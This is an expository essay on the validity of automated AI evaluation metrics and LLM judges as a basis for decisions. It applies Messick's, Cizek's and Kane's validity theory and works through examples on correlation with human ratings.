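# When an automated AI evaluation score is a valid basis for decisions

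## What automated metrics are and how they are usually validated

An automated metric is a procedure that scores the quality of an AI system or its output without a person judging it. Such metrics exist for machine translation, summarisation, question answering and essay marking. Developers use them to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them to show that a new method beats an old one. Both use metrics mainly because people who can judge a text well are slow and expensive, while a metric can score thousands of texts for the price of some computing time.

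Researchers accept most metrics because the scores agree with human ratings, which are judgements of quality by people asked to give them, usually not the people who will use the text. If a metric's scores rise and fall with the ratings on some test collection, researchers use the metric in place of the raters. Deciding whether such agreement is enough to justify acting on a score requires understanding what the metrics compute, how researchers measure agreement, and what "valid" means.

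Scores have not always mattered this much. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) looks back on a career in natural language generation (the production of text by computers) that began with a doctorate in 1990. None of the 25 papers at the field's international conference that year contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. The papers relied on arguments from linguistics or engineering, such as that combining two kinds of grammar made it easier to handle words that depend on each other across a long sentence. By 2000, papers at the same conference used metrics, human ratings and tests with real tasks, but there was no agreed standard. By 2010, the wider field expected a BLEU score in every translation paper and a ROUGE score in every summarisation paper. Both count the words that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. Closeness to a reference stopped making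 sense as a measure of quality when language models began to write as well as the people who wrote the references, and sometimes better. Many researchers turned to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare the outputs of AI systems. According to Reiter, these work well in some uses and badly in others, and many researchers adopt them without checking whether their own use is suitable.

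### One sentence scored four ways

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics by whether they use the words themselves, a numerical representation of their meaning, or the verdict of a prompted language model. An example from Hugging Face's *Metric Card for COMET*, a guide to one widely used translation metric, can illustrate the difference. The German sentence "Dem Feuer konnte Einhalt geboten werden" has the human reference translation "They were able to control the fire", and a system translated it as "The fire could be stopped".

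Word overlap is measured by counting, and *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan et al., 2024) sets out the arithmetic. Two of the five words in the system's sentence, "the" and "fire", also occur in the seven-word reference, so the precision is 2/5, or 0.4. BLEU multiplies this by a penalty for being shorter than the reference, here e^(1 − 7/5) = 0.67, which gives 0.27. The usual form of BLEU also counts shared sequences of two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four precisions. The two sentences share one pair of neighbouring words and nothing longer, so the usual BLEU score is zero without a correction for small samples. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Here that is "the fire", which gives a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/7 and a harmonic mean of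 0.33.

Learned metrics are designed to compare more than exact wording. BERTScore turns each word into a vector that reflects its context and matches it with the most similar word in the other text, so "stopped" can get partial credit for matching "control". COMET is a model trained to predict human quality ratings from the source, the output and the reference. It gives the fire sentence 0.19, on a scale where a copy of the reference scores 1.0 and "The girl went for a walk" scores 0.00. In the card's other example, "Schools and kindergartens were open" scores 0.92 against the reference "Schools and kindergartens opened". A reader of German might well rank the two translations the other way round, because "could be stopped" is close to the original, while "were open" turns an event into a state. The exact figures call for some caution. Hugging Face warns that raw scores from older COMET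 models are good for ranking but have no direct interpretation, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) lists outdated software versions among the things that can distort a score.

An LLM judge gets its instructions in ordinary language. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains the source, the reference and the candidate. The judge must return a whole number from 0 to 100, where below 30 means major errors of meaning and above 80 means near-perfect. The prompt adds that "equally valid alternatives should not be penalized", so for the fire sentence, a judge that follows it should place the translation in one of the upper bands, whatever the word count. Some researchers ignore the judge's printed answer and instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives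 each one. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge that puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" yields 4.4.

A human rater may pick a number on such a scale. Professional translators more often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme described in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025). They mark each stretch of text that contains an error, grade the error's severity and deduct points accordingly, generally 25 for a critical error such as leaving the text untranslated. A bilingual rater who accepts "stopped" would deduct nothing from the fire sentence, though a stricter rater might mark a minor error.

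*MMTE* (2024), a study of how well machines translate metaphors, reports all four kinds of score on the same material. One set of metaphorical sentences translated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, averaged 4.17 out of 5 with human raters. GPT-4o, acting as judge of its own translations, gave 4.69. The same set averaged 0.26 on BLEU, 0.60 on ROUGE-L and 0.764 on BERTScore. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone which metric is right, because human ratings and BLEU, for example, use different scales. But one can check whether the scores rise and fall together over many outputs.

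### The standard validation

Testing a metric is called meta-evaluation, and the procedure hardly varies. Researchers collect outputs from several systems, have people rate them, run the metric on the same outputs, and compute the correlation between the human ratings and the metric's scores.

SummEval, a widely used collection for validating metrics, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 systems. Three experts and five online crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. One summary says the football pundit Paul Merson came on as a substitute, when the article describes him mocking a player who did, and it ends with an invitation to click for Arsenal news. All three experts rated it 1 for consistency, but they rated its fluency 4, 2 and 3. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their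 Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the median expert rating of each summary with scores from two open language models given the same definitions. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) used the same method on 106,000 translated segments, with MQM ratings by professionals as the standard.

Three correlation coefficients dominate. All of them run from −1 to 1.

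- Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores and ratings lie along a straight line.
- Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks, so only the order of the outputs counts and not the distances between them.
- Kendall's coefficient takes every pair of outputs and subtracts the share that metric and raters put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order.

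Suppose raters give five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Both rank the outputs in the same order, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1, but the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers Pearson to 0.91. If the metric's top two scores were swapped, one pair in ten would be in the wrong order, and Spearman would fall to 0.9 and Kendall to 0.8. The choice of coefficient therefore changes how good a metric looks. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), one LLM judge of translated program code reached 0.81 by Pearson, 0.74 by Spearman and 0.60 by Kendall on the same data.

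None of the three detects that a metric is uniformly too harsh. The median expert rating for fluency in SummEval was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but one of the judges that Haldar and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3, matched the expert rating on only 13%. Its Kendall correlation was still positive, at 0.25, while its Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the ratings themselves and not just their order, was −0.38. That judge could be acceptable for ranking summaries, but not for rejecting every summary rated below 4.

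What each point in the correlation represents also matters. Each point is a single output at segment level and a system's average score at system level, so SummEval supplies 1,600 points for the first and 16 for the second. Unbabel's *Running COMET* explains that the COMET software computes a system's score by averaging its segment scores. The fire and kindergarten sentences together would give a system score of about 0.56. If a metric is off by a random amount on each sentence, the errors largely cancel over a thousand sentences, and the averages can put the systems in the right order even though the metric is a poor guide to any one translation. Oliva and colleagues list how each well-known metric was first validated: BLEU and ROUGE at system level only, BERTScore at both levels, and the LLM judge Prometheus at segment level only. All reported good correlations, but on different tasks and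 with different coefficients, so hardly any two of the figures are comparable.

Researchers often decide whether a metric's correlation with human ratings is high enough by comparing it with how well people agree with each other. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), an LLM judge of translations correlated with native speakers at above 0.86 (Pearson) for French and Indonesian and at 0.73 or more for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. COMET and a character-overlap metric correlated with them at between 0.27 and 0.62. Earlier work with the same rating scheme had found a correlation of about 0.48 between one human annotator and another, so the LLM judge is easily good enough by this standard.

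A metric that passes on one kind of material may not pass on another. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, had people rate 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts from 0 to 3. The correlation with those ratings was 0.055 for XCOMET, a later relative of COMET, and −0.115 for BERTScore. One post asks what something cost, using a slang word for money that literally means "metre". The translation asks how many metres the person bought, yet it scores 0.880 on XCOMET. This is the opposite of the error in the fire sentence, where a sound translation scored 0.19.

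### What the words mean

Most of the vocabulary for discussing scores comes from psychology and educational testing. A construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or writing ability, and it can't be observed directly. A criterion is an outside measure used to check the score. *The notion of validity in experimental crowd dynamics* (2021) defines criterion validity as whether a method's results correspond with such a measure. Standard meta-evaluation checks automated scores this way, using human ratings as the criterion.

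Reliability is the degree to which the same thing gets the same score from another rater or on another day. Haldar and colleagues compared each SummEval expert with the median of the other two and found an average alpha of 0.75 for consistency and 0.42 for relevance, so the expert ratings used to validate metrics are much less reliable for relevance. BLEU returns the same score every time it is run with the same settings, but a metric can be perfectly reliable in this way and still measure the wrong thing.

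Validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support a given interpretation and use of a score, so a metric can be valid for one use but not another. For example, in an earlier blog post, *Types of NLG Evaluation*, Reiter accepts that a weak correlation with human judgement might justify using BLEU for quick feedback to developers, but he rejects BLEU scores as evidence in research papers on text generation. The psychologist Samuel Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity, which is still disputed.

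The term "ecological validity" is used in several senses. Egon Brunswik, who introduced it in the 1940s, used it narrowly for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object in the world behind it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it now usually means the degree to which a research setting is indicative of real-world environments or generalises to them, which combines two ideas. Definitions also vary in work on AI evaluation. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) defines ecological validity as how true to reality a system, experiment or metric is, while *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) defines it as how well the conclusions of a laboratory study apply to the target situation.

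Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, propose dropping the term. Of the 118 engineering papers they examined with "ecological validity" in the title or abstract, 44 never used the term in the body and another 37 used it without defining it. The rest meant several different things by it. They recommend replacing it with two terms, using definitions from hearing research. Mundane realism is the similarity between experimental and everyday conditions. External validity is the extent to which results from one context generalise to another. Realism is a property of the method and external validity is a property of the results, so using one term for both invites the assumption that a more lifelike test must give more general results. Showing that it does requires comparison with data from real use, which is often missing.

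The distinction is sound, but dropping the term "ecological validity" is harder to justify. Pinson and colleagues found "mundane realism" in 16 publications in the engineering library they searched, against 1,625 for "ecological validity". This report keeps the familiar term and uses it only to mean the degree to which results from a test setting hold in the setting where people use the system, which Pinson and colleagues would call a case of external validity. In an experiment that Reiter describes, doctors and nurses read computer-written summaries of data on babies in intensive care and decided what to do, in a quiet room, without seeing or hearing the patient. That description is enough to show that the experiment was low in mundane realism, but judging its ecological validity would take evidence from a ward that the results hold there.

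### From score to consequence

A decision based on an automated metric depends on a chain that runs from score to human rating, outcome, decision and consequence. For example, a city that wants to send fire warnings in several languages might pick the translation system with the highest average COMET score. The score stands in for the ratings bilingual raters would have given the translations. Those ratings stand in for the outcome, which is what happens to the people who use the output. Here, that means whether residents understand the warning and leave the building. The decision is the choice of system, and the official who makes it has probably seen only the average scores, without meeting any raters or residents.

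The city's choice of system has consequences beyond any single warning. The city may lay off its human translators. Suppliers who learn how the city chooses may tune their systems to COMET. Hugging Face calls COMET's results unreliable for languages that its underlying model does not cover. If some residents speak those languages, a poor system could keep serving them badly while its average score looks respectable.

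Standard validation tests how well a metric's scores track human ratings. The city official also needs to know whether residents act correctly on the translations that raters like, whether the difference between two average scores is large enough to justify a choice, and how choosing by score will affect the translations the city gets next year.

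## Messick's case for counting consequences as part of validity

A psychologist of the 1940s might have told the city official to go ahead if COMET's scores correlated well with bilingual raters' scores. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Cizek, *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, 2016). The earliest researchers had already thought of validity as a fixed property of a test that a single statistic could capture, according to Shaw and Crisp's *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011).

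Guilford's rule counts too many measures as valid. Suppose that long sentences are harder to translate, so raters tend to give their translations lower scores. The length of the source sentence then correlates with translation quality, which makes length a valid measure of quality under Guilford's rule. A developer who relied on this measure would conclude that a system improves whenever its users write shorter sentences.

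Besides criterion validity, later test developers recognised content validity, which means that the questions cover the subject, and construct validity, which means that scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. In practice they often settled for one type of evidence, such as content for school achievement tests and predictive correlations for employment tests. Shepard (2016) says in *Evaluating test validity* that reformers began to reject this habit in the 1970s.

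Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the reform its best-known form. In a 1989 handbook chapter, he defined validity as an integrated judgement of how far evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" based on scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he explains that validity applies to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, rather than to the instrument, because a score depends on the people who respond and the setting as well as the questions. In one of Shepard's examples, an IQ test may serve well in research on how alcohol in pregnancy affects children's thinking and still be invalid for placing children in special education.

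### Six aspects and two threats

Messick kept a single overall concept, construct validity, and distinguished six aspects of it so that nobody would overlook a kind of evidence.

- The content aspect is about whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and cover its important parts. All the articles in SummEval come from CNN and the Daily Mail, so a metric that does well there has not shown that it can score summaries of hospital records.
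- The substantive aspect is about whether those who take the test really use the processes that its designers assume. For an LLM judge of factual consistency, the assumed process is a comparison of the summary with the article. A researcher could change one name in a summary and check whether the score drops.
- The structural aspect is about whether the way of combining marks fits the construct. In a system's average COMET score, 99 good sentences can make up for one that sends people towards a fire.
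- The generalizability aspect is about how far an interpretation holds across tasks, groups and settings. XCOMET's near-zero correlation with human ratings on Chinese social media posts marks one limit.
- The external aspect is about how scores relate to other measures. They should correlate highly with measures of the same construct and weakly with measures of different ones. Comparing a metric with human ratings usually tests only for the high correlation.
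- The consequential aspect covers the values that an interpretation carries and the effects of acting on it, good and bad. A company that adopts an LLM judge to catch bad chatbot answers sooner has predicted a benefit, and it needs evidence that customers do receive fewer bad answers.

Even the name of a score carries value judgments. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) remarks on the dramatic names of recent benchmarks, such as "Humanity's Last Exam". A high score under that name suggests far more than a high score on "2,000 difficult questions" would.

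Messick accepted that a test could be validated without every kind of evidence, but he wanted a defence of whatever was missing. Most validations of AI metrics report only a correlation with human ratings, with no justification for leaving out other evidence.

Messick also named two ways a measure can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, when the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, tested SummaQA, an automated metric for summaries, against expert ratings of four qualities and found that it responded only to factual consistency. That is a good trait in a measure of consistency, but anyone who reads the same score as overall summary quality leaves out coherence, fluency and relevance.

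Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct raises or lowers scores. Difficult prose in a history exam lowers the marks of poor readers who know the history. COMET's low score for the fire sentence looks like the same fault, since only the wording was far from the reference. A pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test, by contrast, scores too high, and so does a language model whose training data contained the test questions.

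Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on how the score is interpreted. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a score for mathematical knowledge but relevant to a score for the broader quality that American teachers called "mathematical power". Similarly, an LLM judge's preference for tidy formatting is a flaw if its score should measure accuracy, but perhaps not if the score should measure helpfulness to a hurried reader.

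### Which harms count against a score

Messick wanted evidence about consequences to be part of construct validity because consequences, including unexpected ones, help to show what scores mean. He wrote that this evidence "should not be viewed in isolation as a separate type of validity", yet he is often credited with inventing "consequential validity". *On Consequential Validity*, an editorial in a journal of psychological assessment, presents it under that name as his proposal.

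Messick's condition was that harms "should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity", such as the two threats above. Harms that follow from an accurate description of people are problems of social policy and do not make the use of a test invalid.

Suppose some of the city's residents speak a language that COMET's underlying model does not cover. System A translates the city's fire warning into that language correctly, while system B's version tells people to stay indoors. COMET gives both translations 0.70. The city buys B because it is cheaper, and some residents stay inside a burning building. The harm comes from a fault in the metric, which does not capture the meaning of text in that language, so the harm counts against the validity of using COMET for this purchase.

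Now suppose that the metric works well in every language the city needs. It correctly shows that A's routine notices are as good as those of the city's own translators, and the city lays the translators off. The layoffs harm the translators and may be a bad decision. But the harm results from the city's policy rather than a fault in the score, because a perfect metric would have led to the same layoffs.

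The distinction is less clear when the number is accurate but someone misinterprets it, as can happen when A has a high average despite translating one language badly. If the official takes the average to mean "how well residents will be served", it underrepresents the construct. If the official takes it to mean "the quality of a typical sentence", the average is accurate, and buying A is a policy choice to accept worse service for a few residents. An official who never wrote down what the score was supposed to mean cannot tell which case applies.

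### The dispute

Messick's main critics agree that the effects of testing matter. James Popham argued in 1997 that these effects were the right concern but did not belong under the concept of validity. In the same year, William Mehrens objected to confusing the quality of a measurement with the wisdom of what people do next. Cizek repeats Mehrens's example of a man with a raised level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. Whether the reading indicates cancer is a separate question from whether treatment helps him.

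Cizek separates the question of what scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. Good evidence on one cannot make up for missing evidence on the other. Evidence that a biology exam matches the curriculum does not show that schools should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail it, nor does evidence that the exam keeps pupils in school show that it matches the curriculum. Cizek would reserve "validation" for the first question and call the second task "justification", with its own evidence on consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness. He adds that nobody has produced the single integrated judgement that Messick's definition calls for.

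He allows a rare exception, which he illustrates with an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described. Men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line very close to them. The men, whose arms were longer on average, were too cramped to work quickly. Their higher failure rate showed that the test of packing speed was partly a test of arm length, so a consequence did bear on what the scores meant. This exception may be less rare for AI metrics, because user complaints can be the first evidence about a language or topic that the test collection left out.

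Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, narrow the concept further by calling a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A judge's helpfulness scores would be valid if helpfulness is a real property of answers and more of it produces a higher score. This definition leaves out use and consequences. It also leaves out bias and predictive accuracy, as they acknowledge in a passage that Shepard quotes, so someone would have to check for these under a name other than validity.

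Shepard objects that scores in the social sciences have several causes. If both intelligence and practice on similar questions raise IQ scores, most people would dispute the test's validity, yet the causal definition of validity doesn't account for this problem. LLM judges have the same problem, since both the helpfulness and the length of an answer can raise its score.

Shepard argues, against Cizek, that a test's purpose matters long before anyone interprets a score. A test that compares school systems needs to cover the whole curriculum, while a test that helps a teacher plan next week's lessons needs detail on a few skills. Cizek counts a match with the curriculum as evidence of what a score means, but researchers can only check the match once they know which curriculum matters, and that depends on what the scores are for. Shepard doesn't treat the price of a test as part of its validity,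 but does see a validity problem if pupils who can read well get low scores because they don't know how to use the computer.

Shepard also cites *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to choose workers for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. The court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Shepard argues that the testing profession taught judges and the public to understand a valid test as one that is adequate for its purpose, so it cannot now switch to a narrower meaning. The 2014 standards of the main American associations for testing likewise define validity by how well evidence and theory support interpretations "for proposed uses of tests".

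Shepard blames Messick for part of the confusion. His 1989 chapter contained a table with columns for interpretation and use, and rows for evidence and consequences. He placed construct validity in all four cells to show that they belonged together, but the layout encouraged readers to treat them separately. Cizek's division separates the two columns, interpretation and use.

For AI metrics, Shepard's argument about meaning is stronger. A translation's "quality" score is hard to interpret until someone specifies what the translation is for, because a tourist needs the gist of a menu, while a pharmacist needs the exact dose. Cizek's two questions are still a useful check, because an organisation with excellent evidence about what a score means can easily forget that it has no evidence about whether to act on it.

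### Validation as an argument

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane (2013) offers a way to organise validation whichever definition of validity one prefers. He asks whoever proposes to use a score to write out each inference that leads from the test performance to the claim or decision, along with its assumptions. Validation then means judging whether the whole argument is coherent and whether each step is plausible. Each inference needs its own warrant, a reason to believe that the step holds. When the argument ends in a use of the scores, the consequences of that use need evaluating too.

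In Kane's standard example, which Shepard retells, a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires certain algebra skills, that the test covers those skills, and that the remedial course teaches them. It also assumes that students with high scores would not benefit from the remedial course. If everyone did better in calculus after taking the remedial course, the college should offer that course to everyone, however accurate the test is.

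A company might have an LLM judge score its chatbot's draft replies, send those above 80 straight to customers and pass the rest to staff. The argument for doing so could run as follows:

1. The judge's scores agree with expert ratings of the drafts.
2. They will also agree on next month's questions, which may be about a new product.
3. Customers are better off with drafts that experts rate highly.
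4. Staff improve the drafts that they receive.
5. Staff would add little to the drafts that score above 80.

Standard meta-evaluation supports step 1. If step 4 fails because overworked staff approve everything, the company gains nothing from the judge, even if its scores are perfect.

The dispute over definitions affects who has to check the later steps. Suppose a vendor sells such a judge and reports a high correlation with expert ratings. On Cizek's account, the vendor may call the scores validated as a measure of expert-rated quality, and the buyer has to justify sending unchecked replies to customers. On Shepard's account, the vendor should not call the judge valid without naming a use and giving evidence for that use. Either arrangement can fail in practice. *On Consequential Validity* lists consequences among the aspects of validity that test developers study least. In the editorial's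 hypothetical example, a consultant builds a hiring system from tests that predict job performance well. A year later, the hiring decisions turn out to be much less accurate than the tests, because managers ignored some scores and misunderstood others.

No one in this dispute thinks a good correlation is enough to justify a decision. Even Cizek, who argues that consequences should not be part of validity, calls evidence about what a score means "necessary but insufficient" for justifying its use.

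### How AI researchers adopted the theory

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies validity theory to algorithms that score people, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers often train these tools to predict re-arrest. But arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that different groups commit at similar rates, so a tool can predict re-arrest accurately and still be wrong about reoffending. Medical costs are also a poor proxy for health, because racial bias in care makes Black patients' costs understate how ill they are. Coston and colleagues call this problem target misalignment.

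They describe two other mismatches. Attribute misalignment occurs when a tool relies on features with no plausible link to the target, as when developers claim to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Population misalignment occurs when the data come from different people than those the tool will score. Lenders, for example, only see defaults among applicants they approved. In one study, group differences in a model's predictions looked much smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

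Coston and colleagues propose exposing such gaps early by asking a team what it would ask an oracle that knew the future. Staff at a child-welfare hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares this question with the outcomes in its records. A repeat call can occur without any harm, and is more likely for poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. Removal from the home is recorded only for cases the agency chose to investigate. Developers of an AI metric could do the same by asking what they want to know about their users, then checking what the raters recorded.

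Coston and colleagues cite Messick's unified concept of validity, which includes consequences, but they put fairness, privacy and other social values in a separate category. They treat validity as a precondition for assessing those values. In practice, this brings them closer to Cizek's position.

Xiao and colleagues deal with metrics for AI output directly. Their framework, MetricEval, starts with reliability and borrows a model from classical test theory, in which an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. The typical size of the error is then

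σ_E = σ_X × √(1 − reliability).

Xiao and colleagues estimated reliability by running each metric twice on the same outputs and by checking how well its scores agreed across the articles in SummEval. For METEOR, a word-matching metric, the average scores of 17 systems had a standard deviation of 0.38 after rescaling, and agreement across articles gave a reliability of 0.966. The typical error in a system's average score is therefore 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07, and Xiao and colleagues advise against reading much into a gap between two systems smaller than that. This threshold is lenient because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the gap is 0.07 × √2, or about 0.10.

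To find out what the scores mean, Xiao and colleagues checked whether different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated more highly than one expert's ratings of different qualities, as they should. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81 (Kendall). But each expert's coherence and relevance ratings also correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may have been rating much the same thing under two names. A metric that developers validate against these ratings will have the same problem.

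G-Eval, an LLM judge with a separate prompt for each quality, had a similar problem. Its coherence score, produced with OpenAI's GPT-4, had a correlation of 0.65 with expert ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with ratings of fluency and 0.75 with ratings of relevance. A developer who used it to find disjointed summaries might mostly find summaries with clumsy sentences. The evidence is thin, because 17 systems make only 136 pairs, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 depends on the order within about seven of those pairs. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The example still shows the value of checking a score against ratings of other qualities, since comparing the coherence score with coherence ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

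Xiao and colleagues build on Messick, but their MetricEval framework includes no test of consequences. It also does not test whether a metric predicts how systems perform in real use, and the researchers call for datasets that would make such tests possible.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) begin with two steps that come before choosing a metric or building a measurement instrument. They distinguish the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term, from the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition that links the term to things one can observe. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and have annotators count the patterns in each output. People from those groups can challenge the definition without knowing anything about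 the software. They might object, for instance, that it misses the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the explicit definition. Crowd workers for two widely used stereotyping benchmarks had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, and they could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as one. On some tests of mathematical reasoning, models' scores correlate with how often particular numbers occurred in their training data. This is evidence about the substantive aspect of validity, because it suggests that some correct answers may come from familiarity with those numbers rather than from reasoning.

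Wallach and colleagues recommend seven "lenses" for examining validity. One is consequential validity, which Messick rejected as a separate category and which is broader than his consequential aspect. It includes the possibility that annotators will burn out, which matters a great deal but isn't evidence about what a score means. Another of their examples may count against validity by Messick's standard. A company that suppresses all text with a high score might block replies to people from these groups who want help writing about their own lives. If the text scores highly only because it quotes an insult that the writer suffered, the measure is picking up something outside the construct, and the harm counts against its validity.

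This vocabulary is now common in work on AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

### Scoring systems instead of people

Messick wrote mainly about people who take tests, but his definition of a score also covers objects and institutions. He gives the quality of artistic products as an example. Xiao and colleagues compare an AI benchmark to an exam and a metric to the exam's marking scheme.

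Educational testing and AI evaluation differ most in who is harmed by a wrong score. A student whose score is too low may lose a university place, so Messick describes irrelevant difficulty as a major source of unfairness. When an AI system takes the test, the people at risk are its users. They may miss out on a good system if its score is too low, but an inflated score can expose them to a dangerous one. Test questions that leak into training data can inflate scores, so they deserve at least as much attention as unfairly hard questions. Automated essay scoring falls in between, because a machine assigns the score but a wrong score harms the student.

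Generalising from a few questions is also riskier with AI systems than with people. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn fractions first. Exam designers can rely on such patterns, but AI systems may not share them. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems competency tests designed for humans.

Statistical evidence is also harder to gather for AI systems than for exam candidates. An exam board may have thousands of candidates, while Xiao and colleagues had 17 systems, and systems built on the same model or similar data are not independent cases. A developer can also replace a system's model overnight and keep the product's name. Messick called validation a continuing process because the people who take a test and the settings in which they take it change. With AI, the evidence can go out of date even when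 the users and their needs have stayed the same.

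## What agreement with human ratings tells a decision-maker

An editor with two machine translations of a notice and no time to read them can publish the one with the higher metric score. A short calculation converts the metric's correlation with human ratings into the chance that raters would prefer the same translation.

### The odds of picking the better output

Suppose that scores and ratings are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud. If their Pearson correlation is r and the editor draws two outputs at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher rating with probability

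1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The arcsine in the formula comes from an angle. When the rating gap and the score gap between the two outputs are each measured in their own standard deviations, the score gap equals r times the rating gap plus √(1 − r²) times an independent error. On a graph with the rating gap on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis, the possible pairs form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction, so the probability of any wedge is its angle divided by 2π. The output with the higher score also has the higher rating in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Adding the two angles and dividing by 2π gives the formula.

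For r = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/6, or about 67%. For r = 0.7 it is about 75%, and for r = 0.9 about 86%. At a correlation of 0.5, relying on the score therefore leads to only a third fewer mistakes than tossing a coin.

Kendall's coefficient gives the same probability without assuming that the scores follow bell curves. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + Kendall)/2. The LLM judge of translated program code mentioned earlier had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 and a Kendall correlation of 0.60, which both convert to 80%.

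*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) reports that published correlations range from about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries to above 0.9 for learned metrics on translation between well-resourced languages. If the formula applied to all of them, the editor would be right about 63% of the time at the low end and more than 86% at the high end.

These figures are for random pairs, many of which are easy to rank. Real choices are often between outputs of similar quality, such as translations from this week's and last week's versions of a system. The metric's error is just as large for these pairs, but the true difference is smaller, so the error is more likely to put the worse output ahead. If the ratings of two outputs differ by d standard deviations, the probability of a correct choice is Φ(rd/√(2(1 − r²))), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that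 lies below x.

| Correlation | Random pair | Gap of 0.1 SD | Gap of 0.5 SD | Gap of 1 SD | Gap of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 52% | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 53% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 56% | 77% | 93% | over 99% |

Even a metric that correlates at 0.9 with human ratings picks the better of two systems only slightly more often than chance when the gap between them is a tenth of a standard deviation.

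A defender of metrics can reply that a wrong choice between two nearly equal translations does little harm. Under the same assumptions, choosing by score achieves, on average, a share r of the improvement in ratings that always choosing the better translation would achieve over choosing at random. An editor whose metric has a correlation of 0.7 gets 70% of the possible improvement, despite choosing wrongly one time in four.

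That reply assumes that a one-point difference in rating matters equally wherever it occurs. Suppose one fire warning in 100 tells people to stay inside a burning building. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one dangerous warning and one safe one. A metric could rank all of those pairs in the wrong order and still agree with the raters on the other 98%.

### How a high correlation can mislead

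Real scores and ratings seldom form a neat oval when plotted, and very different data can produce the same correlation coefficient. Suppose raters give four good translation systems 80, 81, 82 and 83 points out of 100, while a metric gives them 82, 80, 83 and 81. The correlation is zero, and the metric puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order. Adding a broken system that gets 40 from both raises the correlation to 0.996, although the metric is no better at choosing among the four systems a buyer would consider.

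Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn found in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a few outlying systems could make metrics look much more reliable at ranking the other systems than they were.

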